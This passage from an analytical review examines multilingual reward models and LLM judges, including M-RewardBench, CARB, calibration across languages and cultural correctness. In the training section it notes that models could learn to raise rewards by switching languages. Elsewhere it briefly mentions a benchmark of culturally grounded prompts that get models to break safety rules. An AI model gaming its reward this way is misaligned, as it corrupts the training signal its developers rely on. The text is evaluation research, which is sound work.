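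To summarise such differences, Son and colleagues define a Language Consistency Index. For each language, they take the gap between the average scores of the good and bad answers. They divide each gap by the largest one and average the results:

index = (1/N) × Σ (gap in language i / largest gap)

where N is the number of languages. If the gaps in three languages are 3.5, 2.8 and 1.4, the ratios are 1, 0.8 and 0.4, and the index is 2.2/3, or 0.73. An evaluator with the same gap in every language would get 1.

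The commercial judges scored close to 0.8 or higher, while the open judges and reward models rarely exceeded 0.6. Even a perfectly consistent evaluator would score slightly below 1, because random error inflates the largest of the 122 measured gaps. If the true gap were 3 everywhere and each measurement had a standard error of 0.1, the largest measured gap would be about 3.26 and the index about 0.92.

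### Why both findings can hold

Zhou and colleagues found higher scores in languages with less data, while Son and colleagues found higher scores only for bad answers. These findings are compatible, because the index measures the gap between good and bad answers, not the level of the scores. If the level is the midpoint between the average scores for good and bad answers, then

bad answer's score = level − gap/2

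A bad answer can therefore score higher in one language than in another because scores in that language are higher overall or because the gap between good and bad answers is smaller. The table shows one example of each.

| Language | Good answer | Bad answer | Level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Language with a higher level | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Language with a smaller gap | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

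The bad answer scores 0.5 higher in both of the other languages than in English. Zhou and colleagues analysed only rejected answers, so they would find the same shift in both. The index would be the same as in English for the language with higher scores overall, since the gap between the good and bad answers is still 3. It would differ only for the language with the smaller gap, where the evaluator doesn't give higher scores on average.

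Both things may be happening. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the reward models' scores varied most in English, with a standard deviation of 5.92, and least in Persian, at 4.69. Son and colleagues' finding would predict a narrower range of scores in languages with less data.

But a smaller gap can't explain all of the higher scores. In hard chat, Aya Expanse gave rejected answers an average of 4.16 in English and 4.74 in Hindi. Because the scale ends at 5, the midpoint between its average English scores for chosen and rejected answers can be no higher than 4.58. If the gap had only shrunk around that midpoint, rejected answers would have averaged at most 4.58 in Hindi, so the midpoint must have been higher in Hindi too. Hada and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 gives too many top scores outside English also fits a general rise in scores.

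### Whether translation could explain the shift

Zhou and colleagues treat the 23 versions of each answer as equivalent and describe them as professional translations, but M-RewardBench consists of machine translations that people reviewed. If translation hid flaws such as clumsy phrasing, it would raise the scores of exactly the answers they analysed. The translationese bias that Zhang and colleagues reported fits this explanation, although they tested choices between two texts, not grades.

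Comparisons with English are the most vulnerable to this problem, because only the English answers are originals. On the standardised safety scores, the Llama version of Skywork averaged −2.72 in English, −1.85 in Portuguese and −0.75 in Ukrainian. The Portuguese and Ukrainian answers are both translations, so translation alone can't explain the difference between their scores, which is more than half the difference between English and Ukrainian. However, translation into Ukrainian may have hidden more faults than translation into Portuguese.

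Bad answers also scored higher in MM-Eval's human translations, so the effect doesn't require machine translation. But MM-Eval's bad answers are jumbled text, much cruder than most rejected answers in M-RewardBench, so it doesn't show how much of the half-point shift would remain with professional translations.

### Setting thresholds for each language

If bad answers score higher in one language than in English, a safety filter that uses the same threshold for both will let more of them through. If good answers also score higher by the same amount, raising the threshold for that language fixes the problem. If the gap between good and bad answers is smaller, their scores overlap more, so a threshold that blocks as many bad answers as in English will also block more good ones.

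Zhou and colleagues tested a correction for the reward models. They shifted all the scores in each language by the same amount so that the language's average matched the overall average, which has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each language. This reduced the average acceptance gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points. They also report that the correction removed 100% of the variation between the languages' average scores, which it does by construction.

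Much of the remaining gap may be chance. With 100 answers per language and roughly normal scores, chance alone would leave a gap of about 10 points between the highest and lowest of 23 languages. Zhou and colleagues attribute the rest to differences in how widely scores vary and to items that score unusually high or low in a particular language. Subtracting a constant can't correct either.

The correction also assumes that the answers are equally good in every language, so the calibration needs parallel texts. The filter must identify the language correctly, which is harder for short or mixed-language texts and for languages with little data.

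Mahmood and colleagues calibrate several judges together without human labels. For each judge and language, they calculate

correction = judge's average in the language − judge's average in all languages − all judges' average in the language + overall average

and subtract it from the judge's scores. Suppose two judges both average 3.0 in English, but 4.0 and 3.4 in Swahili. The corrections in Swahili are 0.15 and −0.15, so the averages become 3.85 and 3.55. In English they become 3.15 and 2.85. The first judge is now 0.3 points more generous than the second in both languages, but together they still grade Swahili 0.7 points higher than English.

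The method used by Mahmood and colleagues makes the difference between two judges the same in every language, but doesn't show whether either judge is right. They acknowledge that it can't detect a shift shared by all the judges. They also report that it raised the agreement between five judges' combined verdict and M-RewardBench's labels from 68.7% to 76.6%. That gain is hard to explain, because the corrections in each language add up to zero and so leave the judges' average unchanged.

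### Training on several languages at once

Score shifts can also affect language models in training. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. But if all the answers are in Hindi, adding a constant to every Hindi score doesn't change these comparisons, just as it doesn't change pairwise accuracy.

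The constant doesn't cancel if the answers are in different languages. Suppose four answers are equally good, but the evaluator gives the two English ones 1.0 and the two Hindi ones 1.5. The average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so after normalisation the English answers get −1 and the Hindi ones get +1. Training would then push the model towards answering in Hindi. Zhou and colleagues warn that models could learn to raise their rewards by switching languages. The risk is much smaller if training requires each answer to be in a specified language and compares it only with others in that language.

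In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) deliberately mix languages within a group, because a model may know a fact in French that it gets wrong in Japanese. Their reward comes from a multilingual text model that measures how similar an answer is to a reference answer, rather than from a reward model or a judge. This similarity measure has a comparable problem, since translations with the same meaning score higher for some pairs of languages than for others.

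Before training, Guo and colleagues translate reference answers and measure the average similarity for each language pair, using 30 translations per pair. They then correct each raw similarity score s:

reward = s − λ(average for the language pair − overall average)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose equivalent texts average 0.80 for English and Arabic, 0.95 for English and French, and 0.90 overall, and that λ is 1. An Arabic answer with a raw score of 0.78 gets 0.88, while a French answer with 0.85 gets 0.80, so the Arabic answer now ranks higher. Guo and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the raw score with its position in the distribution of scores for that language pair, which can correct differences in spread as well as in the average. An answer in the wrong language gets a reward of zero.

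With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the full method averaged 32.15 on five benchmarks, compared with 30.42 for ordinary GRPO. The full method also changes the mix of languages and adds a round of fine-tuning before the main training, so this gain doesn't show that calibration helps. Without that fine-tuning, the method averaged 30.44. A similar calibration could work for a reward model's scores, but errors in the translations used for calibration would carry over into the correction.

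### What would settle the direction of the bias

Some of the necessary data probably exists already. Zhou and colleagues calculated pairwise accuracy, so they must have scored the chosen answers too. If the average score for chosen answers rises as much as the average for rejected answers in languages with less data, the evaluators give higher scores overall in those languages. If the average for chosen answers falls, as in MM-Eval, the gap between chosen and rejected answers is shrinking.

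A new test could rule out the other explanations. Professional translators would translate answers written in several languages, so that the English version wasn't always the original. Each judge would grade every version with the same English instructions, and then again with translated ones, to show how much the language of the instructions affects the scores.

Parallel texts can show that Ukrainian answers get higher grades than English ones, but human grades are needed to tell which are right. Ideally, these come from bilingual raters who grade some answers in each language without seeing the same answer twice, because separate groups of raters for each language might grade by different standards. Zhou and colleagues note that 3.5 stars can be the rating of a top restaurant on the Japanese site Tabelog, while 4.5 is ordinary on Google Maps in the United States.

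An evaluator that gives the English version of an answer 3.5 and the Ukrainian version 4.0 is too generous in Ukrainian if the raters give both 3.5, and too strict in English if they give both 4.0. Assuming that the difference between the evaluator's and the raters' grades has a standard deviation of 1 point, about 200 answers per language would give an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 0.2 points. The test would need about 200 good answers and 200 bad ones in each language, because an evaluator that is too harsh on good answers and too generous to bad ones could still have the right average.

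## What the benchmarks can and cannot show about cultural correctness

An answer is culturally correct if it fits the facts, norms and usage of the community whose language it uses. An evaluator could rank answers well in Indonesian, score them on the same scale as in English, and still prefer answers that Indonesians find mistaken or rude. M-RewardBench can't test for cultural correctness, because its questions and labels come from English. A benchmark made of questions about a culture comes closer to testing for it, and the results suggest that general accuracy doesn't predict cultural knowledge well. But a test with one correct answer per question works better for facts than for values.

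### Four ways to get an answer wrong

Suppose an office worker in Tokyo asks a chatbot to help her turn down her manager's invitation to an end-of-year party. The reply could have clumsy grammar, which is a fault of fluency. It could be wrong about when companies hold these parties, which is a fault of cultural knowledge. It could advise her to say she would rather stay home, which breaks a norm if her colleagues would find that rude. Or it could draft the message in the verb forms friends use with each other, which is a fault of linguistic usage.

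An evaluator may catch only some of these faults. The message in casual verb forms may be fluent, so an evaluator that checks only fluency would give it full marks. PARIKSHA suggests that judges can also lack cultural knowledge, since GPT-4 agreed less with native speakers about answers to cultural questions.

### What a translated test leaves out

M-RewardBench's main prompts reflect what people ask in English. They include no requests for help with a message to a Japanese manager or for an explanation of a Thai proverb, so an evaluator's ignorance of these things can't lower its score.

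Gureja and colleagues also didn't add prompts that depend on Indonesian or Greek to replace the ones they removed, such as the request for rhymes with "moon". The test therefore lacks the items most likely to expose a difference between languages.

The remaining pairs keep their English reference labels. This is harmless when the question is about a bug in a program, but when it is about manners or acceptable risk, the label records which answer the makers of an English test considered better. An evaluator that correctly predicts a different local preference is then marked wrong.

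Suppose a benchmark's labels follow English preferences, and local readers would disagree with 3% of them. Two evaluators each get 90% of the remaining pairs right. The one that always follows the English preference in the disputed pairs scores 90.3%, while the one that always follows the local preference scores 87.3%. The benchmark would therefore rank the evaluator that better matches local readers' preferences below the other.

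Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that M-RewardBench doesn't explicitly test cultural preferences and leave this to future work. They also report some cases where the preferred answer seemed to change with the language.

### When native speakers prefer the other answer

These cases came from the check in which native speakers initially disagreed with 13% to 20% of the labels. Gureja and colleagues say most of the disagreements were annotation errors in the safety section, where a speaker had picked a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. They conferred with the annotators and updated the labels to match what the section is meant to test.

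It isn't clear from this account whose labels changed. If the annotators had simply made mistakes, the benchmark's labels would have needed no update. Either way, the higher agreement afterwards shows that speakers could apply the benchmark's policy on refusals once someone had explained it, but not that they would have chosen that policy.

Gureja and colleagues give three examples from Indonesian:

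| Question | Answer marked as better | Answer marked as worse |
|---|---|---|
| How best to destroy an opponent at chess | Advice on playing better | A refusal to help hurt or destroy anyone |
| What happens if someone deliberately takes many sleeping pills | A refusal to give information | A warning of serious complications and even death |
| Whether valerian root or kava can help with anxiety | A refusal to explain how to prepare a home-made remedy or tea | General guidance on preparing one |

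The paper's text presents these as cases where an Indonesian speaker's choice differs from the English label. The caption instead describes the speaker disagreeing with a reward model, in which case the speaker may have agreed with the label. The chess example fits the caption better, since a speaker who disagreed with its label would have preferred a chatbot that won't discuss chess tactics.

If the speaker did reject the labels on the other two questions, one possible explanation is that the speaker made an error. Someone who doesn't know that the safety section rewards refusals may choose the more informative answer. A cautious policy is justified because a person asking about an overdose may be in danger, and kava can be harmful.

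The other reading is that the speaker answered the question correctly. Gureja and colleagues asked for a preference, and a speaker may think that a warning about death protects people better than a refusal. Someone who grew up with herbal remedies might find it strange that a chatbot won't explain how to make a tea. On this reading, changing the label replaces evidence about Indonesian preferences with the benchmark's policy.

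But a real preference isn't necessarily a cultural one. Plenty of Americans might also prefer the warning about sleeping pills. To call the preference cultural, researchers would have to show that Indonesian and American readers choose differently given the same instructions, and M-RewardBench has no such comparison.

### How CARB tests cultural awareness

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark about cultures instead of translating a general one. (The team is not the one that trained DIBJudge, whose first author is also called Zhang.) The Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark, or CARB, has 8,576 items in ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. It covers four domains:

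| Domain | Items | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | 2,080 | Cultural Atlas, a reference website, and MANGO, a collection of statements about cultures |
| Values | 2,496 | The World Values Survey |
| Linguistic | 2,000 | Idioms from language-learning websites and existing datasets |
| Safety | 2,000 | Existing collections of toxic text in several languages |

GPT-4o turned the statements about cultures into questions, such as what a visitor should do before entering a Japanese home. It also translated the knowledge and values prompts from English. So CARB relies on machine translation too, but its questions are about the culture being tested, and their answers come from material about that culture. Translation is a problem for a cultural test mainly when it carries over the wrong questions or labels.

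Each item has one chosen answer and three rejected ones. To produce the chosen answer, Zhang and colleagues gave a strong language model the correct reference material. To produce a rejected answer, they gave a model material about a different culture, such as American or Mexican material for a question about China. They discarded rejected answers that were too similar to the correct reference, and removed prompts that two weak models could both answer correctly. Some answers in the safety section come from models modified not to refuse requests.

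The evaluator must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. This makes its accuracy look lower than it would on pairs. If an evaluator's scores for good and bad answers are normally distributed with equal spread, 76.5% accuracy on four-way choices corresponds to about 89% on pairs.

Three students revised the prompts using the source documents, web searches and back-translation, with guidance from two experts at a translation company. Human annotators also reviewed 200 items per culture. The body of the paper reports over 80% agreement, but an appendix gives 72% on whether the chosen answers were culturally appropriate and 81% on whether the rejected ones were factually wrong. The annotators had the source material and GPT-4 translations, so they could tell whether an answer matched the source, but this is different from asking people in Jordan or Vietnam whether they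 would accept it.

### Evaluators with similar general scores can differ widely on culture

The best evaluator on CARB, a large Qwen3 model used as a judge, averaged 76.5%. LLM judges took seven of the top ten places. The table shows six of those ten, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Evaluator | Type | Ten languages | German | Thai | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | LLM judge | 76.5 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 69.9 |
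| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 75.9 | 85.3 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM judge | 74.7 | 84.5 | 76.8 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 73.0 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 72.3 | 80.9 | 71.8 | 70.2 | 67.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Classifier | 71.0 | 75.3 | 68.6 | 77.5 | 66.9 |

Part of the judges' lead may come from their instructions to assess cultural awareness, including norms, values and linguistic nuance. The classifier models received only the question and the answers. Qwen3-235B was also one of the 24 models that wrote answers for the benchmark, so a preference for its own style could have affected its score.

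Zhang and colleagues also compared evaluators on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB and M-RewardBench. Skywork beat GPT-4o by 9.8 points on M-RewardBench (90.1% against 80.3%) but by only 0.3 points on CARB. Qwen2.5-14B and RRM-7B, a reward model trained to reason before deciding, were nearly equal on M-RewardBench, at 80.4% and 79.9%, but scored 63.6% and 40.9% on CARB, a difference that their general scores would not have predicted.

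The results by language are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues conclude that evaluators do better in languages with more data, but the ten leading evaluators average 74.4% in Thai and 71.6% in English. Their averages are lowest in Arabic, Spanish and English, the three languages that CARB uses for more than one country. These languages have twice as many values questions as the others, and values was the hardest domain. The low English average may therefore come from the mix of questions rather than from poor performance on questions about British or American life.

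Safety was the easiest domain, and most leading evaluators scored around 80% on it. Judges generally beat classifiers on knowledge and linguistic items, but classifiers did better on the English linguistic items. Zhang and colleagues explain that the English answers differ only subtly and that classifiers are better at picking up such differences.

Their example, which asks how to decline a colleague's invitation politely, suggests another explanation. The chosen answer thanks the colleague, mentions other commitments and hopes to join another time. One of the rejected answers expresses appreciation, says the speaker can't make it and suggests maybe joining next time. Many English speakers would find these two answers equally good, so a judge that gives them nearly equal scores may be right. High accuracy on such pairs shows that an evaluator's preferences match the benchmark's labels, which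 is weak evidence that it can judge politeness.

### Whether CARB scores predict useful results

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models that do well on CARB also help language models give better answers to cultural questions. In a best-of-16 experiment, 20 reward models chose among answers by four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The questions came from INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge with an answer key, and from BLEnD and OMGEval, which are open-ended. GPT-4o graded the chosen answers to the open-ended questions. In a separate check, its grades correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators.

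Over the 12 combinations of language model and test, the quality of the chosen answers had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with CARB scores and 0.27 with M-RewardBench scores. The published results are inconsistent, which makes this weaker evidence for CARB than it appears. The quality of a reward model's choices doesn't depend on the benchmark we compare it with, so the quality ranking should be the same in both comparisons, but the paper gives a different one for each. For answers by Gemma 2 9B to BLEnD, the 4-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 ranks seventh of 20 in the comparison with CARB and last in the comparison with M-RewardBench.

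The correlations depend on which rankings are used. If we use the rankings from the CARB comparison for both benchmarks, M-RewardBench's average correlation rises from 0.27 to 0.49. If we instead use the other ranking for Gemma on BLEnD, CARB's correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.04. Until someone establishes which rankings are right, the best-of-16 experiment can't show how much better CARB is.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model on 15,000 prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. CARB scores accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how well the trained models did on BLEnD and OMGEval, while M-RewardBench scores accounted for less than 10%.

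The second figure depends heavily on one entry. The reward model ArmoRM appears twice in the results, and its second entry scores 31% on M-RewardBench, far below what guessing would give. That entry is probably a different model under the wrong name, or an error. Without it, M-RewardBench accounts for 35% of the variation on BLEnD and 23% on OMGEval, while CARB still accounts for about two-thirds. CARB therefore seems to predict cultural performance better, but M-RewardBench has some predictive value too. Some of the training prompts also came from MANGO, which supplied many of CARB's knowledge questions, so the training data and CARB are not completely independent.

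### Whether evaluators respond to culture or to its surface

An evaluator could do well on CARB by picking the answer that mentions the right country. This is a real risk because a rejected answer that Zhang and colleagues based on Mexican material may be obviously off the subject in a question about China. They therefore altered 300 correct answers, 100 each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and measured how the scores changed.

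One alteration reversed the cultural content, for example by changing "Chinese people value collectivism" to "Chinese people value individualism". The others removed explicit mentions of the culture, translated the answer into another language, or rephrased it. A good evaluator should react strongly to the reversal and much less to the other changes. Only three of the ten evaluators tested did so, and they had the highest CARB scores in their groups. The other seven reacted more to superficial changes.

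Two features of the test may exaggerate this problem. First, a person who asks a question in Chinese has good reason to prefer an answer in Chinese to the same answer in Spanish, so an evaluator isn't necessarily wrong to score the Spanish answer lower. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch can lower a score, but argue that an evaluator should handle answers in other languages. Second, for the LLM judges, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer instead of asking it for a verdict. On CARB, this measure correlated with the judges' ordinary verdicts at 0.53 to 0.69, so it is only a rough substitute.

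### A judge that sets local criteria first

To make judges rely less on superficial cues, Zhang and colleagues propose a training method called Think-as-Locals. The judge first writes down what a good answer should contain in the culture concerned, and then compares the answers. Training rewards it in two ways. It gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. It also gets a reward for useful criteria:

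criteria reward = P(correct verdict, with the criteria) − P(correct verdict, without them)

If a judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.55 before writing its criteria and 0.80 afterwards, it receives a reward of 0.25 for the criteria. This discourages criteria that sound sensible but don't affect the decision.

The table shows results in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese for judges with 7 billion parameters. RM-R1 is an earlier method that trains judges to reason, and Zhang and colleagues also retrained it on their own data.

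| Judge | M-RewardBench | CARB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no special training | 77.1 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1, original training | 77.8 | 54.6 |
| RM-R1, retrained on the new data | 79.2 | 75.5 |
| Think-as-Locals | 80.4 | 78.8 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the data. Retraining RM-R1 on the new data raised its CARB score by 21 points, while Think-as-Locals scored only 3 points more than the retrained RM-R1. The method also made the judges less sensitive to superficial changes, which suggests that they learned something more general than the benchmark's answers. But the training could still have taught them CARB's standard for a good cultural answer, and only ratings by people from those cultures could show whether they agree with that standard.

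### One answer for a whole culture

CARB treats the answer about Chinese collectivism as true and culturally appropriate, but it is a generalisation about more than a billion people. A young programmer in Shenzhen may value her independence more than her family's wishes, and an evaluator that favoured answers assuming otherwise would serve her badly. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that language models reproduce and amplify cultural stereotypes. A benchmark with one label per culture can reward models for doing this.

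Surveys of values usually find a range of opinion within each country. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to a question about family duty and 40% prefer another. If the benchmark marks the majority answer as correct, an evaluator that always scores it much higher earns full credit. An evaluator that scores the two answers almost equally may reflect the country's opinions better, but it gets no extra credit for this, and none at all if it scores the minority answer slightly higher.

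A small panel makes the label even less reliable. A majority of three people drawn at random from that country would choose the less popular answer 35% of the time. Adding evaluators or languages to the benchmark would not correct this.

Language is also a rough stand-in for culture. CARB uses Arabic for Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian culture, Spanish for Spain and Mexico, and English for Britain and the United States. Zhang and colleagues justify the language labels by noting that they correspond to major groupings in large international surveys. This is reasonable for a broad comparison, but it leaves out most Arabic-speaking and Spanish-speaking countries, and an average for Arabic could hide that a judge is accurate on Saudi customs but not on Iraqi ones. People who share a country and a language may also differ culturally by region, religion, class or age.

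All ten of CARB's languages are in Joshi classes 3 to 5, so CARB can't show how well evaluators know cultures whose languages have little data. Newer work has started to cover such languages. *TukaBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether culturally grounded prompts in African languages can get models to break their safety rules. The survey cites it as evidence that judges are particularly inconsistent where data is scarce.

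A judge may correctly answer a question about how Koreans address their elders and still prefer a draft email to a professor that uses the wrong level of formality. Questions about festivals, food or visits to people's homes mostly test knowledge of customs, not whether a judge applies it when comparing responses. Tone, politeness and deference to authority also matter in ordinary requests that don't mention culture, such as a complaint to a landlord or a message asking a manager for leave.

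### Why cultural facts are still worth testing

Some cultural questions still have factual answers. A country's national day falls on a particular date, and a dictionary can confirm what an idiom means. An evaluator that prefers an answer with the wrong date or a literal reading of the idiom is wrong regardless of anyone's values. Many customs are nearly as clear. For example, few people in Japan would dispute that visitors should take off their shoes before entering a home.

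CARB's knowledge and idiom questions are its most useful part. If the references are right and the wrong answers are plausible, a low score on these questions is good evidence that an evaluator lacks the relevant knowledge. A high score is evidence that it has that knowledge, but doesn't show that it would recognise a rude email.

A benchmark can also measure correctness on contested values if it records how many people hold each view. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model matches a 60–40 split if it scores the more popular answer about 0.4 higher. A lead of 4 would imply that 98% of people prefer that answer. Either lead would give the same pairwise accuracy, but only the lead of 0.4 would describe the population well.

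### What a test able to detect cultural error would need

The prompts should come from people in the community and include everyday requests as well as questions about customs. The instructions shouldn't mention that culture is being tested. A judge that checks the level of politeness only when instructed to would do well on CARB but miss politeness errors in normal use.

Local writers should also produce the wrong answers, changing one cultural feature at a time. For the email to a Korean professor, they could write two versions with the same content and nearly the same length, one with suitable honorifics and one without. If the evaluator prefers the version without them, neither fluency nor helpfulness explains the choice. The writers could draw on real chatbot mistakes, which are likely to be subtler than answers based on material about another country.

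For norms and values, the test needs many more than three raters per question. An 80% chance of telling a 60–40 split from an even one requires about 190 people. This is too expensive for thousands of questions but feasible for a few dozen, and existing national surveys could supply the share of people giving each answer for some questions. The benchmark should publish these shares instead of only the majority view, and describe the raters.

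A comparison group would settle cases like the Indonesian ones. Researchers could show Indonesian and American readers careful translations of the question about sleeping pills, ask which answer they prefer, then explain the safety policy and ask again. If 70% of Indonesians and 50% of Americans preferred the warning, about 93 readers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both groups preferred it equally often, the dispute would be about the policy, not Indonesian culture. If Indonesian readers still preferred the warning after hearing the policy, changing the label to a refusal would hide the kind of disagreement a cultural test is meant to detect.
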